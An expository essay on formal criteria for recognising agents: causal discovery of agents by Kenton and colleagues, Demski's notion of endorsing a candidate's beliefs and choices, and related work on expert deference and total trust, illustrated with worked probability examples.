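Kenton and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of variables with an example about a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. Three people model this, each with a different set of variables:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
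| blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
| thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

If people measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. A model that leaves out the blueprint shows only that the factory would produce a different thermometer, so the procedure labels the thermometer a decision. More generally, if a model omits the real decision, the procedure labels that decision's effects as decisions, and if it omits the real utility, the procedure labels that utility's causes as utilities. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But anyone who used the second model to locate the agent would identify the thermometer instead of its designer.

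The number of agents the procedure finds can also depend on which variables are included. In an actor-critic learning system, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. With all the variables included, the procedure finds two agents, one trying to predict accurately and the other trying to get a high rating from the critic. With fewer variables, it finds a single agent that tries to influence the reward.

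Kenton and colleagues warn in the paper that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure discovers any agents. In the later discussion with readers, they expected agency to still be present at a different level of detail, even if the number of agents and the labels changed, but they had no results to confirm this.

A system can also fail to count as an agent because the model leaves out most of what it can do. MacDermott and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn to keep it green. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. Abel and colleagues argue, following Lotfi Zadeh, that whether a system is even adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we agree to count.

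Two observers who agree on the variables and on how to measure and set them should still get the same graph from the same experiments, whatever they believed beforehand. But the graph shows only whether a mechanism responds, so a slight response counts as much as a complete change of policy. This is one reason MacDermott and colleagues prefer a graded score, although theirs doesn't yet use interventions.

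### Whether anyone can run the experiments

Leventov doubts that the procedure is a valid way to discover agents from data. A programmer can set every mechanism in a simulation directly, but in the real world we often can't change a mechanism and know it only through its effects. In that case, he says, the mechanism is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination". He also argues that people can change their policy after a single event, which undermines the assumption that mechanisms stay fixed within an episode. Another reader thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

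The procedure can also require too much computation. To establish that there is no arrow between two variables, the procedure as written has to try every combination of values for all the others. With 20 yes-or-no variables, that is 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations for a single pair. In the same discussion, Kenton and colleagues estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but that is only about as fast as the number of pairs grows. They mention that faster methods exist, which require further assumptions.

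They reply that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, and that this was never the main purpose. They think the definition is valuable because the experiment could be run in principle, which makes people state their assumptions precisely. This is a good defence, and the recommender example supports it, but the definition is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether an unfamiliar system is an agent.

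A positive result from the experiment is easier to interpret than a negative one. A candidate that fails to adapt may not be an agent, but it may also have missed the change, lacked time to learn, or already been following the policy that is best after the change. Humans are the easiest candidates to test because we can tell them what has changed. A passenger on the way to the airport can ask the driver which route they would take if the bridge were closed, without having to close it.

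## Endorsement: the observer would make the same choice

A passenger who doesn't know the city can't judge whether the driver's answer about the bridge is good, but if they had to drive, they would take the route the driver named. Demski bases his criterion on this willingness to copy. An observer sees a candidate as an agent pursuing some goal if, after learning what the candidate chose, the observer would make the same choice to pursue that goal. Applying the criterion requires only the observer's existing beliefs, not experiments on the candidate.

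### Vingean agency

Demski began with a situation he described in 2022, in which an observer recognises an agent but can't predict it. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to serve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can't say what she will do next, and he can narrow down what will happen only by working out what would be good or bad for her goals. Demski calls this *Vingean agency*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself.

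Bob hardly needs to attribute beliefs to Alice. Suppose he knows that she wants some cheese, and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is on the left. If she turns left, he can conclude that the cheese is probably there. Before she moves, if he thinks she has seen the cheese, he assigns probability 0.3 to her being certain that it is on the left and 0.7 to her being certain that it is on the right. His best estimate of her probability for "left" is therefore 0.3, the same as his own. This makes Vingean agency hard to reconcile with the usual picture of an agent, which has both probabilities and utilities.

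If Bob comes to understand the world better than Alice does, her Vingean agency disappears. Demski describes a spectrum from an Alice who knows everything Bob knows and more to an Alice so simple that Bob can predict her completely. In between, each knows things the other doesn't, so Bob has to keep track of her beliefs separately from his own. For example, an onlooker who saw the experimenter put the cheese on the left may expect a mouse that didn't see this to go right.

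A reader of Demski's post didn't see why it was a problem that this kind of agency disappears on close inspection. We can predict that a helium balloon will rise by comparing the densities of two gases, or by adding up the forces from every molecule. The second method makes the first unnecessary, but it doesn't show anything wrong with the idea of density. Demski replied that his worry was about expected utility theory, which makes no empirical predictions and is no longer connected to the other things we associate with agency. He compared this to studying a balloon one atom at a time without any notion of uncertainty. We would notice that the balloon swells when the air gets warmer, but we couldn't connect this to the atoms, because entropy and temperature make no sense without uncertainty. On this view, a theory of agency should include the observer's ignorance.

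Another reader questioned whether Bob can always make do with his own beliefs. Suppose Alice has just invented general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. He knows she believes that time and space are relative, but doesn't know what this means, so he should go on using Newton's physics to predict where things will land. Demski answered that Bob can accept the sentence without understanding it, much as we accept that car mechanics often need wrenches without knowing when. He was less sure what to say if Alice covered a whiteboard with unfamiliar mathematics. Bob can't adopt any of it as a belief because he can't tell what it is about, so he can only keep a separate record of what Alice tends to write.

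### Endorsing a belief

The definitions of 2023 begin with beliefs and work up to choices. Let P₁ be the observer's probability distribution and P₂ the candidate's. The observer *belief-endorses* the candidate on a question X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

for every probability p that the candidate might report. In words, if the observer supposes that the candidate gives X a probability of 0.9, the observer's own probability for X, given that supposition, is also 0.9.

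Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and the candidate glimpses it from across the room. The candidate sees the right side 90% of the time, whichever way the coin landed. If the coin looks like heads, it reports a probability of 0.9 for heads, and otherwise it reports 0.1. The observer hasn't seen the coin. On learning that the candidate reported 0.9, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P₁(heads | "0.9") = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

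The same calculation for a report of 0.1 gives 0.1, so the observer endorses the candidate's belief about the coin.

Suppose the candidate has the same eyesight but is overconfident, and reports 0.99 or 0.01. The observer knows that a report of 0.99 means only that the coin looked like heads, so it still calculates a 0.9 probability of heads and doesn't endorse the candidate's belief. It wouldn't endorse an underconfident candidate that reported 0.6 either. Belief endorsement therefore requires only that the candidate be right as often as its reports imply, not that it be perfectly accurate.

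The observer can endorse a belief that differs from the one it holds now. Before learning the report, the observer gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the candidate gives it 0.9 or 0.1. A reader suggested a simpler rule, that the two distributions must agree about X. Demski rejected it because we could never improve if we endorsed only our own opinions. The candidate doesn't endorse the observer's belief about the coin in return, because a candidate that saw heads would stay at 0.9 after learning that the observer gave heads 0.5.

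The observer doesn't have to learn the report for any of this to apply. Demski defines endorsement by conditional probabilities, which he describes as a plan for updating. He suggests the word *deference* for cases in which the observer really does learn the candidate's belief and adopt it. The two can come apart, since people don't always carry out their plans. An observer can find out now whether it endorses a candidate, but it might not find out whether it would defer until the time came, and the time may never come. (The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had already proposed that a person's present beliefs should stand in this relation to their own future ones.)

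If the candidate can report any number between 0 and 1, each exact report may have a probability of zero, and the textbook definition of conditional probability would then divide by zero. Demski follows philosophers such as Alan Hájek, who treat conditional probability as a basic notion that doesn't depend on the division. For example, we can reasonably discuss how likely a meteor is to hit land if it hits the equator, even though the equator is a line and the chance of hitting it exactly is zero.

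### What the quotation marks do

The quotation marks in the formula stand for a translation from mathematical statements to events. "P₂(X) = 0.9" is a statement about a mathematical function, P₂, but the observer's distribution covers events in the world, such as the candidate saying "ninety per cent" or a needle stopping at 90. To use the formula, someone has to decide which events count as the candidate having which beliefs. Demski compares this to Gödel's method of encoding statements about arithmetic as numbers, so that arithmetic can refer to them. He admits he isn't entirely clear about what the quotation marks do.

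The candidate's state is a variable that can take several values, and the observer has to interpret those values as probabilities. If the candidate raises its left hand whenever the coin looks like heads, the observer has to read a raised left hand as "0.9 for heads". Under the opposite reading, the same gesture means 0.1 for heads when the observer's own probability is 0.9, and endorsement fails. The observer has to choose the reading by checking how the candidate's probabilities relate to the coin, because examining the probabilities alone doesn't show which reading is right.

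This step is also a weak point, because a sufficiently free translation makes belief endorsement automatic. Suppose the observer knows from experience that someone is coming up the stairs with probability 0.7 when a stair creaks and 0.1 when it is silent. If we translate a creak as the report "0.7" and silence as the report "0.1", the observer endorses both reports. In general, we can translate each value of any variable into the probability the observer would have after learning that value. The formula then holds because we chose the translation to make it hold. The overconfident candidate also passes if we read its "0.99" as 0.9. To use belief endorsement as a test, we need to justify the translation independently of whether the candidate passes.

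One reader thought the definitions assume too much, because they apply only to things that already have beliefs or take actions. We can predict that a mountain will wear down without knowing much about the chemistry of rock, just as a passenger can predict where a drive will end without knowing the turns. But a mountain has no probabilities for anyone to endorse. Demski acknowledges that for now he borrows the notion of belief from other theories. He hopes for a representation theorem that would derive both belief and agency from the observer's point of view, but he hasn't proved one.

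### Endorsing a choice

We can extend the formula from probabilities to any quantity V, such as the number of minutes until the next bus. Write E₁ for the observer's expectation and E₂ for the candidate's. The observer *expectation-endorses* the candidate if

E₁(V | "E₂(V) = x") = x

so that on learning that the candidate expects a wait of 12 minutes, the observer expects 12 minutes too. Belief endorsement is the special case in which V is 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false, because the expectation of such a quantity is just the probability of X.

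Expectations don't work for choices, however. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and let V be the number of the winning door. A candidate whose expectation of V is 2 may be certain that the prize is behind door 2. It may also have no idea where the prize is, since (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Or it may know that the prize is behind door 1 or door 3, with equal probability, in which case it should not pick door 2. Averaging makes sense for minutes, but the door numbers are only labels, so the observer needs to know which door the candidate would pick.

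Demski therefore introduces a *choice function*, C. It takes a set of available options A, a utility function U and some beliefs, and returns one of the options. The simplest choice function returns the option with the highest expected utility. Others search for a while and return the best option they have found, or pick at random from among the better options. The observer endorses the candidate's choice, for the goal U, if

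C₁(A, U | "C₂(A, U) = a") = a

for every option a that the candidate might choose. On the left is what the observer would pick from the same options, for the same goal, given that the candidate picked a.

In an earlier version of the definition, Demski assumed that the observer always finds the option with the highest expected utility. He changed this because it gave the observer unlimited computing power. Suppose the options are 79, 83 and 89, and the goal is to name a number that divides 8,051. An observer with unlimited computing power already knows that 83 does, and learns nothing from a pocket calculator. It would endorse the calculator only if it expected no mistakes. An ordinary person who hasn't done the division would take whatever number the calculator gave, even if they thought the calculator was slightly unreliable. The general definition can describe this person, because their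 choice function includes the limits on what they can work out.

The divisor example is a case of *selection endorsement*, in which the utility of an option depends only on the option itself. The number 83 divides 8,051 whatever the weather is doing. In *control endorsement*, the utility also depends on the state of the world. Opening door 2 is a good choice in a world where the prize is there and a bad one otherwise, so U now takes two inputs, the world and the option. If the observer maximises expected utility, the condition becomes:

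the option b that maximises E₁[ U(world, b) | "the candidate chose a" ] is a

Demski identifies control endorsement with Dennett's intentional stance. An observer that control-endorses the candidate for a goal sees the candidate as an agent pursuing that goal.

The distinction comes from an earlier essay, *Selection vs Control* (2019). A typical selection process is a search program that tries options in turn, evaluates each one, and outputs a single answer. A typical controller is a heat-seeking missile, which follows only one path and can't go back to try another. Many systems fit both descriptions. A chess program is a selector when it compares moves in its search and a controller when it plays a real opponent. We can describe a smart thermostat as controlling the temperature of the whole house, or as selecting "on" or "off" according to its readings. But in the second description, the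 utility function has to contain every assumption built into the thermostat about how its readings relate to the house. Demski therefore expects anything that is good at controlling to be simpler to describe as a controller.

Suppose the candidate in the coin example now chooses as well as reports. If the goal is to guess the right side and the candidate guesses heads, the observer's expected utility is 0.9 for guessing heads and 0.1 for guessing tails, so the observer also guesses heads. The observer would copy the overconfident candidate's guess too, because that candidate's guesses are no worse than those of anyone else with the same eyesight.

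Overconfidence matters again if the options have different stakes. Suppose the candidate can either pass or bet on heads, winning 1 if it is right and losing 20 if it is wrong. Betting is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is above 20/21, or about 0.952. If the coin looks like heads, the overconfident candidate gives heads a probability of 0.99, so it expects to gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79 and bets. The observer gives heads a probability of 0.9, which makes the bet's expected value 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it would pass.

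| Task | What the candidate does | What the observer would do on learning this | Does the observer endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the probability of heads | says 0.9 | say 0.9 | yes |
| State the probability of heads | says 0.99 | say 0.9 | no |
| Guess the side | guesses heads | guess heads | yes |
| Bet on heads, to win 1 or lose 20 | bets | pass | no |

The first two rows are choices too. Suppose we penalise a stated probability by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the chance of heads is 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 for stating 0.9, and about 0.098 for stating 0.99. Every number other than 0.9 has a higher expected penalty than 0.9 does. Statisticians call such a rule a *proper scoring rule*, because people do best under it by stating the probability they believe. If the utility function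 is a proper scoring rule, belief endorsement becomes a special case of control endorsement, with accuracy as the goal.

Demski uses this link to explain meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an older family of theories, in which what a representation stands for depends on the biological functions of whatever produces or uses it. Demski drops the biological requirement and says that a symbol means what it has been optimized to correspond to. The observer treats a symbol as being about X if the observer endorses it for the goal of being accurate about X. This separates what a word means from what we can infer from it. For example, some people say "infer" when they mean "imply", so hearing "infer" is some evidence of either meaning, but teachers and dictionaries keep the meanings separate by correcting the mistake. A liar who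 claims to be rich optimizes the claim for its effect on the listener, not for accuracy, so its meaning comes from the wider community of speakers instead of from the liar.

### How this differs from a theory of preferences

The representation theorems start with the candidate's preferences, and Savage's theorem derives the candidate's beliefs from them. Endorsement starts with the observer's beliefs instead. The observer treats the candidate's choice as evidence, as Bob did when Alice turned left, and doesn't need to know what the candidate believed. The candidate's choices only have to track, according to the observer's beliefs, what would serve the goal. Endorsement also doesn't require imagining the candidate absent, which Demski objected to in Yudkowsky's measure. The observer is still a kind of baseline, but its distribution can be what it actually believes, including that the friend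 at the wheel knows the way to the airport.

Savage's approach also requires the candidate to have preferences about impossible options, such as a picnic that is sunny if and only if it pours. Endorsement considers only the options the candidate actually has, and it doesn't require checking that choices in one situation are consistent with choices in another. For example, a passenger can take someone's advice about which road to use even if that person's choices between Allais's lotteries violate Savage's axioms.

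Endorsement still requires some hypothetical choices, but the observer makes them. The formula has to hold for every choice the candidate might make, including choices it never will. For example, a passenger who trusts the driver completely must have some idea of what they would do if they learned that the driver had turned onto a footpath. One passenger would conclude that there was a good reason and make the same choice, while another would conclude that the driver had fallen asleep. Only the first endorses the driver, even if the driver never leaves the road. Such questions are far easier to put to a passenger than to an ant, but the passenger's answers may be just as hypothetical as the preferences that Demski objected to.

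Representation theorems and the definition of endorsement differ most in where the utility function comes from. A representation theorem derives it from the candidate's preferences, while the definition of endorsement takes it as an input, so an observer endorses a candidate only *as optimizing* a particular utility function. *Selection vs Control* gives a reason for making it an input. A controller need not contain an explicit statement of its goal, so we can measure its success by different utility functions, but none of them is the correct one.

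This is harmless as long as somebody specifies the goal, but a criterion of agency has to apply to candidates whose goals we don't know. One simple answer would be to call a candidate an agent if the observer endorses it for *some* utility function.

### A goal that every candidate achieves

This version of the criterion excludes nothing. Take anything at all that can turn out in more than one way, such as the direction in which a boulder rolls, and treat its outcome as a choice. Now define a utility function that rewards matching it:

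U(world, b) = 1 if b is what the candidate did in that world; 0 otherwise

Suppose the observer learns that the boulder rolled east. Picking east then matches the boulder's direction with probability 1, so it has an expected utility of 1, while every other direction has an expected utility of 0. The observer therefore picks east, and would have picked west if the boulder had rolled west. The argument works for any candidate and any observer, because the probability that the boulder rolled east, given that it rolled east, is 1 whatever else the observer believes.

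The matching function is a relative of the history function, which made every system a maximiser of expected utility, but it is even easier to construct. We have to know where the boulder rolled to write its history function, but we can write the matching function before the boulder moves, because it is the same wherever the boulder rolls. We also can't exclude the matching function by requiring the observer's choice to be the only best one, because under this function it already is the only best one.

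The trick depends on a feature of control endorsement that Demski finds a bit strange. The utility function takes both a world in which the candidate has already acted and an option that the observer imagines in place of that act. If we required the imagined option to replace the act in the world too, every option would match itself and get utility 1, so the observer would no longer have a reason to copy the boulder.

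But with a slightly different utility function, the boulder passes again, much as the ball on a hillside did when we judged systems by their final states. Suppose the function gives 1 for going downhill, and the observer can't see the ground. When the observer learns that the boulder rolled east, they infer that east is downhill and pick east. Replacing the boulder's movement doesn't change the slope, so east is still the right choice. We can't forbid utility functions that reward matching some feature of the world, because that would also rule out the goal of guessing a coin correctly.

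### Three restrictions on the goal

Demski remarks that endorsement gives a better interpretation of something if the utility function is simpler, which suggests one possible restriction. A preference for simpler functions counts against a chess program's history function, as before. But the matching function is just "do what the candidate did", however long the game goes on, and that is shorter than the rules of chess, which we would need to define winning. So if we prefer the simplest utility function for which the observer endorses the candidate, we may always end up with the matching function.

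Before the game, the matching function gives us no reason to expect one move over another, or a win over a loss. "Wants to win" at least predicts the result. If we weigh simplicity against predictive success, as Orseau and colleagues do, we can reject the matching function. But their method requires working out which actions would best serve the goal, and Bob can't do this for Alice. He would instead have to score the goal on results he can predict, such as who wins.

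Even then, the verdict depends on how many cases we consider together. In a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski imagines gas molecules drifting by chance into the shape of "1+1=2". The hypothesis that gas forms true statements does badly for gas in general, but very well for that patch at that moment. He suspects that we have to be able to judge things individually. If so, an accident can look optimized, and we can exclude such accidents only by requiring that an optimization process actually produced the thing we are judging. Demski treats this as a choice between two senses of "optimized" and doesn't settle on either. His 2023 definition of endorsement doesn't require a thing to have been produced by optimization.

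A stricter restriction is to use the observer's own utility function, so that nobody can invent a goal to fit the candidate. Demski calls this *absolute endorsement*, which means that the observer, on learning what the candidate chose, would choose the same thing for the observer's own purposes. This excludes the matching function unless the observer really wants to match, like a court stenographer whose job is to write down whatever the witness says.

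Absolute endorsement is a demanding form of trust. If Alice absolutely endorsed everything Bob did, she should be willing to let him rewrite her own source code. Demski suggests that this kind of endorsement may be useful for thinking about AI systems that accept correction, but he doesn't intend it as a criterion of agency, where it would exclude anyone whose aims conflict with the observer's. In his summary, we endorse an agent's reasoning as a way to achieve its goals, which needn't be ours. For example, a chess player who forgot to study an opening may learn a great deal from an opponent's reply, and would play the same reply from the other side of the board, even though it doesn't help their own position.

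The remaining restriction is to name the goal before learning what the candidate does, and to justify it by something other than the fact that the candidate passes the test. We might say in advance that the boulder is trying to reach the village to the north. An observer who knows where the village is would go north whatever the boulder did, so the observer doesn't endorse a boulder that may roll east. A friend who says they are driving to the airport has told us the goal. This is the obvious way to use the definition, and it fits Demski's version, which takes the goal as an explicit input.

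Even if we name the goal in advance, the formula can count something that does nothing as an agent. Suppose the goal is to keep out a draught and a door has rusted shut. The observer would keep the door shut anyway, and learning that it is shut doesn't change that choice, so the observer "copies" the door and the formula holds. Demski's informal account is that we perceive agency when something does a thing *better* than we would, but the formula doesn't include that condition. We could add it by requiring that learning the candidate's choice raises the observer's expected utility. This would exclude the door but not the candidate that glimpsed the coin, since learning its guess raises the observer's chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 0.9.

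Because the observer names the goal in advance, they can also miss an agent by naming the wrong goal, as with the flawless navigator in the maze. A negative result shows only that the candidate doesn't appear to be pursuing the named goal.

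## Degrees of endorsement and the alternative of total trust

An observer either endorses a candidate or doesn't. Suppose one candidate glimpses a coin and correctly identifies which side is up 90% of the time, while another is right 60% of the time. An observer who hasn't seen the coin would copy either one's guess, so endorsement doesn't show that the first has better eyesight. Demski addresses this by comparing candidates with each other. Alice would copy Bob's choice if she knew only his, and Carol's if she knew only hers. If she knew both and they differed, she would copy Carol's, so she evidently trusts Carol more.

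Demski calls this *conditional endorsement*. For a given utility function U, the observer endorses Carol given Bob if

the option c that maximises E₁[ U(world, c) | "Bob chose a" and "Carol chose b" ] is b

for all the choices a and b that they might make. In words, once the observer knows what Carol chose, nothing that Bob might have chosen would lead it to choose differently.

Demski hoped that this would put candidates in order, or at least in a partial order, where some pairs might not be comparable. An order has to be *transitive*: if Carol ranks above Bob and Dave ranks above Carol, Dave ranks above Bob. Demski wrote that he expected this but hadn't checked it. It is easy to expect, because if Bob's choice never leads us away from Carol's, and Carol's never leads us away from Dave's, it is hard to see how Bob's could lead us away from Dave's.

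### Three guesses about a coin

One reader found a way. The sides of a fair coin are marked 0 and 1, and the goal is to match the side that landed up. There are three candidates:

- Y looks at the coin and gives the wrong answer 1 time in 4.
- Z looks at it too and gives the wrong answer 1 time in 100, independently of Y.
- X plays 1 if Z has given the wrong answer, and 0 otherwise.

X's play carries no information about the coin or about Y, so an observer who learns the choices of X and Y goes with Y. When Y and Z disagree, the observer goes with Z. Either Y alone is wrong, with probability 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.2475, or Z alone is wrong, with probability 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, so the odds in Z's favour are 33 to 1.

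If conditional endorsement were transitive, the observer would also stick with Z after learning X's choice. But if X plays 1, the observer knows that Z is wrong and picks the opposite side.

| The observer learns the choices of | It then picks | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Y's answer | 0.75 |
| Y and Z | Z's answer | 0.99 |
| X and Z | Z's answer if X plays 0, the opposite if X plays 1 | 1 |

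The observer doesn't endorse X given Z either, so X and Z aren't comparable. This happens because each comparison adds a different piece of evidence. Endorsing Z given Y only means that Y's choice can't overturn Z's, but X's choice carries information that Y's doesn't.

The same reader described a version with beliefs. Y and Z each err 1 time in 4, and another candidate, A, hears both answers and reports the resulting probability of side 1: 0.9 if both say 1, 0.1 if both say 0, and 0.5 if they disagree. (The comment gives 15/16 where Bayes' rule gives 0.9, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The observer endorses Y's belief given X's play, and A's given Y's. But if A reports 0.9, Z must have said 1, so if X reveals that Z was wrong, the observer is certain of side 0.

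Demski found the example interesting and wondered whether some other measure would be transitive. The reader suggested requiring that candidates carry no information about one another, but thought full independence was probably too strong. The requirement works for simple guesses about a fair coin, where the candidate that errs less often always wins. But it would exclude most of the advisers people want to compare. For example, two doctors who trained at the same hospital tend to make the same mistakes.

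### Ranking by expected success

We can recover an order by ranking the candidates by how well the observer expects to do by copying each one alone. Copying Z succeeds with probability 0.99, copying Y with 0.75 and copying X with 0.5. This order is transitive because it ranks numbers, and the differences between the numbers measure how far apart the candidates are.

However, the order holds only for one utility function and one distribution. If the goal is to say whether Z was wrong, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, X always succeeds and the other two do no better than chance. An observer who thinks that Z errs 40% of the time would put Y first. The scores also measure each candidate in isolation. X has the lowest score, but an observer who already has Z's answer would find X's answer more useful than Y's.

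In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell offered a way to compare sources of information without choosing a utility function. In his sense, one source is at least as good as another if everyone deciding about the matter would do at least as well with it, whatever their utilities and prior. He proved that this happens exactly when we could imitate the worse source by adding noise to the better one. We can imitate Y by reversing Z's answer at random about 24.5% of the time, which raises the error rate to 25%. We can imitate X, as far as the coin is concerned, by ignoring Z and playing 1 at random 1 time in 100. Z therefore ranks above Y, and Y above X, for any bet on the coin, even if the coin is biased. The order is transitive because noise added to noise is still noise.

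Blackwell's order helps when it can rank two candidates, but often it can't. If one candidate can see only whether a prize is behind door 1 and another can see only whether it is behind door 3, neither is a noisy version of the other, so the order doesn't rank them. The order also compares candidates' information rather than their choices. A candidate that always names the wrong side of a coin is as informative as one that always names the right side, since the observer can reverse its answers. But an observer who wants to match the coin wouldn't copy its choices, so it fails Demski's test for that goal.

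### Endorsing one's future self

Van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle* (1984) has the same form as belief endorsement. Under this principle, my current probability for rain, given that tomorrow I will assign it a probability of 0.7, should be 0.7. In Demski's terms, people ought to endorse the beliefs of their future selves.

Demski drops the "ought". He wants to study a relation that may or may not hold between any observer and any candidate, and he thinks it is sometimes irrational to endorse one's own future beliefs. For example, someone planning a night of heavy drinking may expect to be 95% sure at midnight that they can drive home safely, but that is no reason to be 95% sure now.

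Endorsement also differs from deference, Demski's word for actually adopting the candidate's belief or choice on learning it. A patient who intends to follow the surgeon's advice whatever it is, but panics and goes home on hearing "operate", has endorsed the surgeon's choice without deferring to it. If agency depended on deference, whether the surgeon counted as an agent would depend on whether the patient panicked. Philosophers who write about experts usually use "deference" more broadly, for whatever relation our opinions should have to an expert's.

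### Experts who doubt themselves

A difficulty with Reflection identified in that literature also applies to endorsement. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert *modest* if it isn't certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. For example, the best-informed person in a room may well not know that they are the best informed.

The following invented story fits one of their examples. A group of walkers has two map-readers, Ann and Ben, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. "The expert" means whichever of them is better. The observer knows that if Ann is the expert, she gives a probability of 0.9 to being the better map-reader, and that if Ben is the expert, he gives himself 0.8 and so gives Ann 0.2.

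Suppose the observer learns that the expert gives Ann 0.9. Only Ann assigns that probability, so the expert is Ann, and the observer's probability that she is better goes to 1, but Reflection requires it to be 0.9. Whenever we learn exactly what a modest expert believes, we also learn that those beliefs are the expert's, which the expert wasn't sure of. So nobody can satisfy Reflection in full while leaving open that the expert is modest.

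Yet the observer has good reason to rely on this expert, who is closer to the truth than the observer both if Ann is better (0.9 against 0.5) and if Ben is better (0.8 against 0.5).

Demski's definition is less exposed to this problem than Reflection, because an observer endorses a belief about a particular topic. The observer can endorse Ann's belief about where the path goes without endorsing her belief about her own ability. But the two beliefs are hard to separate when her doubt about her ability affects what she does.

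One popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Ann would then be certain that she is better, which matches the observer's opinion. Dorst and colleagues show that this principle is far too permissive. Suppose that whichever of the two is better gives a probability of 0.8 to the *other* being better. After learning that it is the expert, it would also become certain that it is better, so the observer satisfies New Reflection. But if the expert had to bet on who was better without learning this, it would always bet on the wrong person.

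### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues therefore start from decisions. We defer to an expert, on their account, if we would rather let it make any decision for us, using its beliefs and our utilities, than make the decision ourselves with the beliefs we have now. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on expectations called *total trust*. In the notation used for endorsement, the observer totally trusts the candidate if

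E₁(V | "E₂(V) ≥ t") ≥ t

for every quantity V and every threshold t. If we learn that the candidate expects a wait of at least 12 minutes, we should also expect at least 12. Expectation endorsement has "exactly" where total trust has "at least", and this is what makes room for modest experts. On learning that the expert gives Ann at least 0.9, the observer goes to 1, which is allowed.

One half of the proof shows that if total trust fails, there is some decision the observer would do better not to hand over. Suppose, for example, that when the candidate expects a gamble to pay at least £10, the observer expects it to pay only £8. The choice is between the gamble and a certain £9, and the candidate's estimate is never between £9 and £10. The candidate takes the gamble whenever its estimate is £10 or more, and the observer expects to lose £1 each time compared with taking the £9. The observer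 would therefore do better to take the £9 itself. The other half, that total trust makes it safe to hand over *every* decision, is much harder to prove.

The map-readers show how letting someone decide differs from endorsing the decision. The expert has three options:

- a bold bet on Ann, which wins 1 if she is the better map-reader and loses 20 if she isn't
- a cautious bet on Ann, which wins 0.5 or loses 1
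- no bet

If Ann is the expert, the cautious bet is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 to her and the bold one is worth −1.1, so she makes the cautious bet. If Ben is the expert, he makes no bet. An observer who had to choose alone would also make no bet and get 0. Letting the expert choose is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, so the observer should let the expert choose. But if the observer then learned that the expert had made the cautious bet, it would know that Ann was better and would prefer the bold bet.

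If we would copy a candidate's choice whatever it turned out to be, then by our own judgment, letting it choose is at least as good as any option we could fix in advance. Endorsing a choice is therefore stronger than being willing to let the candidate choose, even for a single decision.

Total trust has to cover quantities as well as probabilities. Kevin Dorst had conjectured that trusting the expert about every proposition, including conditional ones such as "rain if the wind changes", would be enough. A computer search found a counterexample. The observer gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble pays 29, −3 and −13 on them respectively. The expert has one of three sets of beliefs, under which the gamble's expected value is 6.9, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively, so the expert always accepts. The observer trusts the expert about every proposition but expects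 to lose 0.26 on the gamble, and would rather decline.

The observer totally trusts the candidate exactly when it expects the candidate's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on *every* measure of accuracy that is a proper scoring rule. One such measure isn't enough. Suppose the observer gives an event a probability of 0.4, but would raise this to 0.8 on learning that the candidate gives it 0.9. Measured by squared distance from the truth, the candidate is still more accurate on average. But at 0.9 the candidate would accept a bet that wins 15 if the event happens and loses 85 if it doesn't, and the observer, at 0.8, would not want it to.

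This suggests another ranking, which places Z above Y if the observer expects Z to be at least as accurate on all of these measures. The relation is transitive because each measure's ranking is, and it no longer depends on choosing one utility function. Unlike Blackwell's order, it takes the candidates' reports at face value, so a source that is always wrong doesn't rank highest. It still depends on the observer's distribution and leaves many pairs unranked.

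### Trusting a forecaster about rain only

A commenter on Demski's post proposed using total trust, or some version of it, instead of endorsement. One attraction is that a candidate can be too cautious and still be trusted. The observer doesn't endorse the underconfident candidate that reports 0.6 instead of 0.9, but can still trust it about the coin. The observer neither endorses nor trusts the overconfident candidate.

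In its full form, though, total trust covers every decision, so almost nobody qualifies for it. We trust a weather forecaster about rain, but not about whether to throw out old bananas (an example from Dorst and colleagues). The obvious response is to restrict the condition to quantities that depend only on the question at hand, and also require the corresponding inequality for "at most".

For a fully confident expert, unrestricted total trust is the same as Reflection, but the restricted versions differ even without any modesty. Take four equally likely days, which is another of their examples with the labels changed:

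| Day | Forecaster's probability of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rain |
| 2 | 0.6 | rain |
| 3 | 0.6 | dry |
| 4 | 0 | dry |

When the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6, the observer should give it 0.5, so the observer doesn't endorse the forecast. But the probability of rain is 2/3 given a forecast of at least 0.6, and 1/3 given a forecast of at most 0.6. Both satisfy total trust, which requires the first probability to be at least 0.6 and the second to be at most 0.6.

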